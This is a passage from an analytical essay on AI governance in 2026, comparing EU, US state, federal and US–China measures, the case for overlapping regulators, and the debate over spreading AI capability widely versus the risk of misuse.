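China has been friendlier to international rules, at least in public. In a joint statement with the Netherlands, it supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Supporting rules in general requires little of a government. China would show a much stronger commitment by accepting inspections of its own military laboratories.

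The rules that do bind developers come from below the global level. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover if they break the EU's rules. This moves authority above the nation state, but the law rests largely on the power over their common market that member states had already given the EU. A developer can also avoid the rules by not selling in the EU.

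In the United States, California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. The federal government has relied more on a voluntary White House accord. Trump and six technology companies signed it in September, and it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If those challenges succeed, authority will move from the states to Washington, but developers may face fewer binding rules.

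Some of the pressure for rules comes from the AI industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some kind of slowdown, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Like countries in the model, companies are tempted to keep going because one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. A law like the one Ansari wants could solve that problem among American companies, but not between America and China.

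| Measure | Who holds the authority | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two national governments | No penalty announced |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Each national government | No written commitment |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | Yes, with fines |
| California and New York laws | State governments | Yes, with fines |
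| Companies' calls for a slowdown | Each company | No |

None of these measures creates an authority over both the United States and China. A disaster may still lead to global rules, but in 2026 shared dangers mostly led to talks between rivals and to binding rules where governments already had the power to make them.

### Several overlapping authorities

It may be better if no single body regulates AI. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the plane first and European regulators soon followed. The American regulator, which had approved the plane, grounded it only after they did. A single world regulator that had approved the plane might have let it fly for longer.

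Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of missing a serious danger in a new model. If three regulators test the model independently and any of them can block it, the chance that all three miss the danger is less than 3%. If they all use the same test, the chance is still 30%, so overlap helps only if the regulators work differently. Overlap also raises the chance of blocking a safe model. If each regulator has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27%.

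Authorities overlap when they can regulate the same company, as California and the EU can if it operates in both places. But where authorities are separate, a developer can release a model the EU has banned in a country with no rules, and the ban then does not protect anyone from a virus that the model helps to design. A choice of authorities does not guarantee good treatment either. In the experiment on delegation, leaders often exploited members who were free to leave. Having several authorities is a good safeguard against one regulator's mistakes, but for the most dangerous systems they need a common minimum standard that no country can opt out of.

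### Spreading AI capability widely

Some writers want to avoid concentrated control by giving more people capable AI. Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier* describes a movement away from trying to control a few very powerful systems. Its supporters would rather build AI that follows individual users' wishes, helps people work without replacing them, and can run on local computers. If such AI keeps millions of people economically useful, they keep some bargaining power with governments and companies. Wide access could also create something like Assadi's defensive advantage, for example if every small bank had AI that could fix its software as fast as hackers could attack it.

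Leicht supports these ideas but sees strong incentives against them. Companies earn more from AI that does a whole job than from AI that helps a person do it, and a person with a chess computer could beat the computer alone for only a short period. Many people may prefer an undemanding job or a government payment to constantly struggling to keep up with machines. Governments also dislike giving up control. Leicht notes that the United States let others share in running the internet and then tried, mostly without success, to regain influence over it, so officials may be less willing to give up control of AI.

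Xi has promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries, and The Daily Jagran reports that he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. This would give poorer countries more suppliers to choose from but also increase Chinese influence.

The main objection to wide access is that it lets more groups cause a catastrophe. If ten groups can design a dangerous virus and each has a 1% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one releases it is about 10%. With a thousand groups, it is nearly 100%. This is a strong argument against publishing a model that can design such a virus, but not against giving everyone a good tutor or translator. Anthropic already tries to separate the two by offering Fable to everyone and making organisations apply for Mythos.

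Leicht thinks supporters of wide access will have to separate economic uses of AI from military ones in a similar way if they want governments to agree. He suspects this will be difficult, because the ability to automate work and research is valuable to companies and armies alike. If the best system for running a business is also the best for planning a war, a government that fears its rivals will want to control who has it.
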